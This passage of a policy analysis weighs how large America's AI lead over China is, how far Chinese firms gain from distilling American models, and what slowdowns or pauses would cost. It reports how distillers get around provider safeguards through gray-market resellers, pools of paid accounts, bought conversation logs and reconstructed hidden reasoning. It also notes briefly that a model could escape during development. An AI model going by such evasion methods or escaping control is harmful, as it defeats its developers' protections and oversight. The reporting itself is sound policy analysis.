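ChinaTalk relies on an estimate of distillation's effect by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that gap alone should put America about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that, leaving an American lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag.

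Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These numbers are rough because IFP had little evidence on distillation, and part of it came from DeepSeek's own experiments. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model went from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is a big gain, but both models belonged to DeepSeek, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a company near the frontier gains from copying a somewhat better American model.

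Other published figures agree with IFP's but are not independent of it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, puts the value of distillation at about seven months, citing an American industry estimate. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, is also the source for the claim in Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation.

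The conversion from compute to months is just as uncertain. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which makes each doubling worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. On the other side of the calculation, ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it.

### The dispute over distillation

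In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The agencies named six companies, including MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They said DeepSeek had used American models to help train V3 and R1, and that its training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of the data. By mid-2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The companies got around American restrictions by using "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where requests come from, and by spreading requests over pools of paid accounts.

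In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by Chinese companies. About 13 million were by MiniMax, which mainly targeted agentic coding (writing and testing software with little supervision). In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million in three months.

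China's Commerce Ministry denied the agencies' allegations and replied that America had "extensively distilled Chinese models," according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, among other models, to generate early training data. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to contain Chinese developers.

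Much of the Chinese reply defends distillation rather than denying that it happens. When American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July, their counterparts called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes that exchange and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese researchers were using American models' answers, code and solutions to hard problems as training data, and that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

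Chinese companies certainly distill American models on a large scale, but message counts don't measure how much this helps them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most distillation is fairly benign work that many different models could do, such as cleaning up data the developer already owns. It calls the impact of the operations that Anthropic described in February "very mixed." Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model an excellent start in reasoning, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it.

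*China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that a steady lag of a few months is more consistent with copying, in a cycle of distilling and releasing, than with independent innovation. But two countries whose compute grew at the same rate would also stay a steady distance apart, even if neither copied the other.

Chinese developers also innovate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs. If they were consistently better at this research, they could make up for a shortage of chips without copying anyone. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is no particular reason companies with little compute would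 find better methods faster than companies with a lot, which can run more experiments. American companies can also use the methods that Chinese developers publish. This reduces the benefit to China but doesn't remove it, since methods that save chips are most useful to companies that are short of them.

### American defenses as a test

The American companies have begun to cut off distillers' supply of data, which should help show who is right. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated filters to flag attempts at extraction, and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic reported that early evidence pointed to a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These protections could cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 percent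 of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and several already exist. Distillers can buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills. An agent mostly edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, where the customer can record its actions, and anyone can check the resulting code by running it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill.

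If IFP is right and the defenses hold, China's lag should grow toward 13 months as Chinese companies release models trained without American data, but if Beren is right, it should hardly change. The wider gap in November 2026 isn't enough to tell which of them is right, because Washington was restricting China's access to chips at the same time.

### Chips made, bought and rented

Fist and colleagues estimate that America has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute and a tenfold advantage in using it (IFP's 16-fold figure compares the leading companies). Export controls account for much of the production gap. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has been unable to sell them to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

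China narrows the gap by using American chips. Fist and colleagues list four ways Washington has let this happen: it approved sales of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200, did too little to stop smuggling, chose not to enforce rules on foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and let Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

Renting is the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get access to American AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.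 By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI compute.

Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't yet replace them. Only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Heim wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made about three million processor dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited capital held back Chinese start-ups as well.

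The United States could therefore offset a slowdown by reducing China's compute. If doubling American compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, then so does halving China's. By this measure, the lead would stay the same if the United States halved both its own compute and China's. Fist and colleagues think that tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. At 3.25 months per doubling, a rise from tenfold to a hundredfold would add almost 11 months to the lead. Adding that to their eight-month estimate of the present lead and seven months for stopping distillation gives about 26 months, in line with their best case of over two years.

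Washington has started to move in this direction. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. On November 16 the government said it would restrict China's access further. But new limits work best on chips that China rents or has yet to buy, and they give Beijing more reason to build its own. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese policy had apparently been to promote domestic chips even if this caused near-term shortages. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200 after Washington approved its sale.

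### Limits on compute or on automated research

If the United States halved the compute its companies could use to develop models, their compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, or from four doublings to three. The American lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25.

That assumes that each doubling is worth the same amount, that Chinese compute grows as it otherwise would, and that American compute resumes its growth after the cut. It also assumes that distillation is still worth 6.5 months. If it were worth only three months, IFP's 13 months would imply a present lead of ten months, and halving American compute would leave 6.75. If it were worth ten, the present lead would be three months, and halving would eliminate it. Neither of these present leads fits the measured lag, so the table keeps the present lead at 6.5 months and adjusts the value of compute to match.

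| Value of distillation to China | American lead without it | Value of each doubling | Lead if US compute is halved | Lead if US compute is quartered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 2.4 months | 4.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 3.25 months | 3.25 months | 0 |
| 10 months | 16.5 months | 4.1 months | 2.4 months | 0 |

(The last entry would be negative, but a country can't overtake another by copying it.) Perhaps surprisingly, this kind of slowdown looks worse if China depends more on distillation, because the more China gains from copying, the more compute must contribute to progress to explain why America is still ahead.

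The table leaves out how an American slowdown would also slow China. As the gap closes, Chinese developers have less to learn from American models. If distillation always recovers half of the lead that compute would otherwise give America, halving American compute shrinks that compute lead from 13 months to 9.75 and the actual lead from 6.5 to 4.9. America then loses 1.6 months of its lead instead of 3.25. ChinaTalk itself thinks such limits would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

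A fixed ceiling on American compute would be more dangerous than a single cut, because Chinese compute would keep growing toward it. The American lead would last for two doublings of Chinese compute if distillation remained worth 6.5 months to China, or four if its value shrank along with the gap. How many years those doublings take depends mostly on China's access to chips, and therefore on export controls.

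The effect of limits on automated research is harder to quantify because nobody knows how much the automation is adding. It depends on how much the limits would slow American progress. The next table shows how long a 6.5-month lead would last. In the middle column, China continues at its present speed, as the race argument assumes. In the last column, distillation always closes half the distance between the American frontier and what China could achieve alone.

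| American speed | China's speed unchanged | Distillation closes half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | 26 months | 52 months |
| Half of normal | 13 months | 26 months |
| Complete halt | 6.5 months | 13 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety work. A 12-month delay would put the United States 5.5 months behind in the first case and leave it half a month ahead in the second. With drafting, the American lead can therefore cover about one extra year, but not two.

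Fist and colleagues describe a form of pacing that would be fairly easy to reverse. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into putting existing AI to wider use. Because the companies would keep the chips, they could return them to automated research if China got too close.

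### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies develop models as fast as before but test them longer before release. Chinese developers can't distill a model until they can use it. If distillation saves them about six months and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose access to roughly six months of new models to learn from.

ChinaTalk estimates the public American lead over China at about seven months and adds two months for unreleased models, which makes the true lead about nine months. If American companies delayed releases by another six months and this did not slow China at all, the public lead would shrink from seven months to one, while the true lead would stay at nine.

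If the delay did slow China, America's true lead would grow. Without distillation, China would be about 15.5 months behind America's best models. With the delay, the best model China could copy would be eight months old, which is 7.5 months ahead of what China could build alone. If copying closed about half of that gap, China would be about 12 months behind America's best models and four months behind its best public ones.

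On these figures, a delay could continue indefinitely without using up the true lead. The public lead would run out if the extra delay reached seven months in the first case or 13.5 months in the second, and the best model on the market would then be Chinese. American companies would lose sales well before that, although ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain that revenue.

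Delaying release, however, does not reduce the dangers inside the companies. Capabilities would keep growing at full speed, and a model could escape during development, before any release test. Fist and colleagues also warn that a growing gap between internal and public models could give a company a great deal of economic power. They write that AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced state-backed attackers from stealing a model's trained parameters, and a delay would not change that.

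### A full pause

If American AI development halted completely, Chinese developers could still distill the American models already on the market. They would probably keep closing the gap at roughly their usual speed and reach today's public American level in about 6.5 months. After that, they would have no better American models to distill. If reaching that level with only their own chips and ideas would have taken 13 months, their progress might stall until their chips and ideas caught up.

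On IFP's figures, the lead would therefore last between 6.5 and 13 months. The upper end falls to 9.5 months if distillation is worth three months, and rises to 16.5 if it is worth ten. American companies' unreleased models might add another two months. By this estimate, a six-month pause would be fairly safe, but the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed end date and could easily outlast the lead.

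If American companies fell behind during a pause in training, they would still have their data centers. With 16 times the compute, they could expect to regain the lead after restarting, as long as they had kept their researchers and continued buying chips. However, a pause would make stealing models more rewarding. A stolen model normally goes out of date within months, but one stolen at the start of a pause would still be among the best in the world when it ended.

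### Adaptation, time and automated research

Distillation is partly a choice, so China's dependence could change, which these calculations don't account for. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese developers copied Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast." ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has since banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons were fear of the White House and a concern that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. If American models stopped improving, other companies would also have that second reason to stop distilling.

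Moving away from copying would take a lot of compute, because the alternative is large-scale reinforcement learning. American companies now use more than half of their compute for it and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Chinese companies would have to do the same with far fewer chips. A short American slowdown would probably end before they had adjusted, but one lasting several years might leave them more independent than before.

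A long slowdown would also give China time to make more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that America's compute advantage will decide the race if it ends in the 2020s, but says China would be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement came only in the 2030s. A deliberate slowdown could delay it until then. This is a good argument against an open-ended American slowdown, but it gives little reason to oppose a six-month delay.

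The most serious objection to the reassuring numbers is that China could automate its AI research. That research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk thinks that agentic coding is where China has gained most from following America and is closest to catching up. If China automated its research while America restrained its own, the table of speeds would be too optimistic. Suppose automation doubled China's speed while American companies continued at their normal rate. China would gain a month every month, and the 6.5-month lead would be gone in 6.5 months. Automated researchers also need chips, so China's chip shortage would limit how far it could speed up, but nobody knows by how much.

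The objection also changes how much error a government can tolerate. When progress is steady, misjudging the lead by three months means being three months behind for a time. If the first country to fully automate its research then pulled away, the same mistake could be irreversible. Halving American compute would leave a lead of only slightly more than three months.

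## Whether China is racing, and how belief in a race spreads

China is plainly competing with the United States in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence first. In the American debate, supporters of the race argument confuse the two when they treat China's ambitions for its AI industry as proof of a race to superintelligence, while critics make the same mistake when they conclude from the lack of a superintelligence program that there is no race.

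The premise that China will keep developing AI could hold even if China doesn't want superintelligence. A country that wanted only better factory software would still keep improving its models, and would eventually overtake the United States if American companies stopped for long enough. China's aims matter more to the rest of the argument because they affect how hard Beijing would push to get ahead, what it would do with a lead, and how much it would give up by agreeing to a limit.

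### The government's plans

China's State Council set out in its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The target concerned industry, and Futurism quotes it as bringing the competitiveness of China's AI industry to a "world-leading level."

Chinese leaders have also described AI in terms close to Washington's, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told its members that AI was a strategic technology and that officials must master high-end chips and basic software. The same year the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers." An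 American official who read only these remarks could reasonably conclude that China was racing.

China's detailed plans, however, put little emphasis on AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive blueprint of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through different industries, mainly to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits the government only to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence," which suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that outthinks people.

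Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI, and the researcher Kristy Loke explained this emphasis in The Wire China in 2025. Beijing hopes that adopting AI will help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought that current methods were a promising step toward it but probably not enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports a similar account from a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo, who said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that the idea doesn't drive Party policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote a year before AI began to speed up its own development so visibly, and the advisers may have changed their minds since.

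A policy of applying AI widely is not necessarily peaceful. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* lists surveillance and military modernization among the uses that Beijing expects to add to China's "comprehensive national power." China could use AI to strengthen its army and police a great deal without seeking superintelligence.

Chinese leaders also talk about keeping AI under control. At the April 2025 session Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges." That summer Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that called for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair. A few months earlier, Chinese policy experts and scientists had launched, with government support, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

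Such statements are easy to make, and Chinese officials also use "control" to mean control of political speech. The national rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require security assessments, registration of algorithms and adherence to "core socialist values." But regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri considers this a Chinese version of the American habit of giving up oversight to compete, though the evidence is more circumstantial because Beijing debates its policies in private.

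### The companies' ambitions

Some Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have said they are pursuing it too. The companies' conduct fits these claims. Companies that cared only about cheap tools for manufacturers would have less reason to distill the newest American models on the scale that American agencies allege, or to release models as close to the frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

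Chinese AI companies have far smaller budgets than American ones. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its public offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Leading Chinese companies also have about a sixteenth of the compute of leading American ones. Critics of the race argument often cite such figures as evidence that China isn't trying to win, but budgets also depend on what companies can afford, and American export controls are one reason Chinese companies have so few chips.

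Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, both think a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. American observers who look only for giant data centers could therefore miss serious Chinese work on AGI.

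China is putting state money into AI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. Because this money covers a whole sector, it is better evidence of the industrial policy in the AI+ Initiative than of a project to build one superhuman system.

### What outsiders can tell

Foreign analysts have to infer Beijing's intentions from speeches, published plans and rule changes. They can also look for physical signs. A state project to build superintelligence would need a great many chips under one management, but Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralize compute. Rendall and colleagues also say they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

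Beijing's support for open-weight models also suggests that China is not racing. A government that expected its best models to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to encourage companies to let foreigners download them. But Beijing could change this policy quickly, and openness suits a country that is behind. Beijing also appears to be growing more cautious, as it has reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States, where they might give away secrets or be detained.

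The lack of a visible Chinese superintelligence project is more reassuring if such a project would be hard to hide. If an analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that a secret project exists, and a 70 percent chance that it would have left visible signs by now, finding no signs should lower the estimate to 11 percent. If the chance of visible signs were only 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to 26 percent. China's chip shortage makes the 70 percent figure more plausible, because a big project would have to take chips from companies that badly want them.

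### The race as a Western story

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (posted in 2025, published as a book chapter in 2026) makes the best-known case that the race is largely imaginary. Amadori and colleagues quote his conclusion that the idea of a US-China race to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger forms of this story. The existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise do not think the two countries are racing to AGI.

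Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss superintelligence, and he thinks AI may at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects that Americans attribute this belief, and a plan based on it, to the Chinese government, which has shown little sign of either.

He wrote the follow-up, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It covers who spreads the story and what they gain, including how technology companies and investors used the race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. The Transformer article is based largely on this paper.

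Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is a "fiction" holds up well if "race" means a crash program by Beijing to dominate the world through superintelligence, since nobody has produced good public evidence of one. The claim is weaker as an account of how the story began, because American alarm took off in 2017 in response to the Chinese government's published plan to lead the world in AI by a set date. It is weaker still if "race" means a contest to make the best models, since Alibaba and DeepSeek are clearly competing in it. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Edelman, a participant, says that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race." Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition and its risks are real, but that Washington should look more closely at the idea of a finish line that brings permanent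 advantage.

Critics should also apply the same test to both countries. If China isn't racing because its government hasn't committed itself to AGI, it is hard to say the US government has been racing either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which resembles China's aim of leading an industry. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington's approval of H200 sales to China doesn't look like consistent racing. In both countries, companies are pursuing AGI while the government supports them mostly for other reasons. The American companies, though, are richer, have many more chips and talk about AGI much more.

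### How a story could become true

A race that begins as a misunderstanding can become real through a security dilemma. One country declares that it is in a race, limits what its rival can buy and builds up its own military AI. The rival feels threatened and speeds up. The first country then takes the rival's progress as proof that it was right. Werner (2024) described this loop in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, two years before Amodei's essay, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls it a "snowball effect." The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

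The step from talk of a race to controls on chips is well documented. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips in October 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Axios reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials got the impression that the officials cared most about keeping China from winning in AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China went further and recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

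China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. Werner presents both as retaliation for American policy, but the fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so China had been trying to build up its chip industry long before the American export controls of 2022. The controls probably made that effort larger and more urgent. According to Phenomenal World (2025), they are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

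All this shows that China responded in chips, but not that Beijing turned to superintelligence. More than three years after the controls began, Beijing still promised only to explore paths to general AI in its new five-year plan. This is awkward for critics who make both of Ó hÉigeartaigh's points, that China isn't racing and that American talk of a race will make it do so. Americans have been talking this way since 2017, and if the talk had as much effect as the warning implies, there should be more signs of China racing by now. The critics can reply that Beijing has not yet taken American claims about superintelligence seriously, and that its response would be much stronger if it did. That is plausible, and the events of 2026 may change Beijing's mind.

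In September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, responded with one of his own. He warned that certain nations and organizations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. KPBS reports that he cited the capabilities of American companies' technology, including Anthropic's. A spy chief has his own reasons to warn of foreign threats, but models that Americans see as their protection evidently look like weapons to Beijing.

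*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Three days later it published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese commentators argued that Amodei and the politicians who opposed him both wanted to hold China back. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Americans make the same argument against trusting China. The Chinese version is just as hard to disprove, since the commentators counted both an offer to slow down and a refusal as evidence of hostility.

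Amodei asked for both Chinese cooperation and continued limits on China's chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told reporters that each country wants to be sure the other cannot cut it off from technology it needs, and asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. The limits protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work, but they also make his offer of cooperation less believable in Beijing.

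DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same." He was using a Chinese success to justify dropping American rules, though a model released that same day could hardly have been Trump's reason for dropping them. Sacks also passed over the binding rules that Chinese companies had been under since August 2023, although those rules mostly concern content and barely address catastrophic risks.

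American talk of a race can also weaken the case for safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's 2025 action plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but outsiders would rarely see this kind of damage. American policy has also cut some of the ties that might have reassured each side. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that Chinese institutions were left out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the campaign to slow China has upended progress toward a global framework for AI safety.

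Katzke and Futerman warn that China might also respond to the fear of falling behind with force. Werner thinks it could try to disrupt the production of advanced chips, most likely through a move against Taiwan. When people try to frighten Washington into action by saying that victory in the AI race will be irreversible, they send Beijing the same message.

The theory of the security dilemma assumes that both countries mainly want to be safe. If the Chinese leadership wanted to dominate the world whatever America did, American restraint would not reassure it. China's published AI plans don't settle which is true. But a policy such as not announcing a race for global dominance looks sensible either way, because it helps if China mainly wants to be safe and does little harm if China wants to dominate.

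### China in American lobbying

In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to Transformer, which cites *The New Yorker*. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Nine years later, there is no public evidence of such a project. Also in 2017, Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with America in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The first two predictions failed, at least for the best models.

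At first, companies mostly used the race argument to oppose rules that had little to do with advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His prepared notes added that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* lists many later examples. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials wrote in a public letter that new antitrust laws would hand technological leadership to China. A week later, it emerged that all twelve had ties to big technology companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* counts the race among the key arguments used against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability.

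Defense contractors used the arms-race argument to ask for spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells data software to armies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

In 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause in AI development, Senator Mike Rounds and Palantir's Shyam Sankar replied that it would help China. Amodei told Congress the same year that a pause would only hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China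 take the lead on AI."

The largest fight has been over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the race to China. OpenAI and Google had asked the federal government to override state rules. OpenAI's submission, which also asked for looser copyright limits on training data, mentioned China more than 30 times. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements with the same message. Since August 2025, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose candidates whose policies would, in its view, help China gain superiority in AI.

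The companies have a reasonable complaint about state laws, since following dozens of different sets of rules is expensive. But that is an argument for one national law, which could be as strict as any state's. Competition with China makes a single set of rules more urgent, but it doesn't show that those rules should be weak.

People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to keep China from catching up. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. In 2021, while technology companies were warning that antitrust laws would help China, Biden said in an order that the right response to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. So someone who accepts that America must stay ahead of China still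 has to work out whether selling chips or breaking up a large company would help.

### A narrow gap and a wide one

Politicians have used both a small American lead and a large one as a reason not to regulate. Sacks argued against Biden's rules in 2025 by citing how close DeepSeek was to its American competitors, and Trump argued against a slowdown in September 2026 by citing America's lead.

A person could consistently oppose safety rules whether the US lead is narrow or wide, since a narrow lead leaves no room for delay and a wide one may be worth keeping. But then no measurement of the lead would change their advice. Anyone who opposes safety rules because of the lead should be able to say how long a lead would be enough to allow such rules, and Qian found that people in Washington could not.

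Critics of the race argument can also use either number. Abiri cites the shrinking gap in test scores between American and Chinese models, from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, as a reason to keep safety rules. He argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting protection for a lead that can disappear so quickly. Others point to America's much larger supply of compute and conclude that it can easily stay ahead while being careful. These arguments are compatible, but they share a weakness with Sacks's and Trump's, which is that the size of the gap doesn't decide the conclusion.

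### Self-interest and truth

OpenAI would gain from looser rules whether or not China was about to catch up. That doesn't count against the race argument, but it makes OpenAI's warnings about China weaker evidence, since the company would have reason to give them in either case. Its listeners therefore need evidence that it doesn't control, such as tests by the American and British governments. Those tests show that Chinese models are only months behind. They can't show that Beijing wants superintelligence, the claim for which the companies have offered the least support.

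People who gain from promoting the race can also sincerely believe in it. Werner finds that the early writings of Amodei and Altman show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest, and shares their belief that the technology is too powerful for America to let a rival lead. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that some promoters of the race believe in it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

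The critics have interests of their own. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, as the article discloses. Abiri teaches at a Chinese university. Chinese officials who call talk of a race fearmongering would benefit if Washington believed them and lifted its limits on chips. Li Yong, a commentator in *Global Times*, sees self-interest in Amodei's request to slow down, calling it an excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Anthropic might benefit if its competitors slowed down, but Amodei asked for limits on Anthropic too and offered to let outsiders check that it kept to them.

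## Cold War estimates of a rival's strength

Between 1942 and 1992, the United States repeatedly had to guess how far a secretive rival had progressed on a new weapon. Historians can now check some of those guesses against declassified papers and defectors' accounts. People who doubt that China is racing can cite the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that never existed. Supporters of the race argument can answer with the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came years before the CIA expected it, and with the biological weapons that the Soviet Union kept developing after signing a treaty that banned them.

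### The German bomb and the Manhattan Project

German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, and many in the Allied countries feared that Germany was as much as two years ahead in developing a nuclear weapon, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs would be ready.

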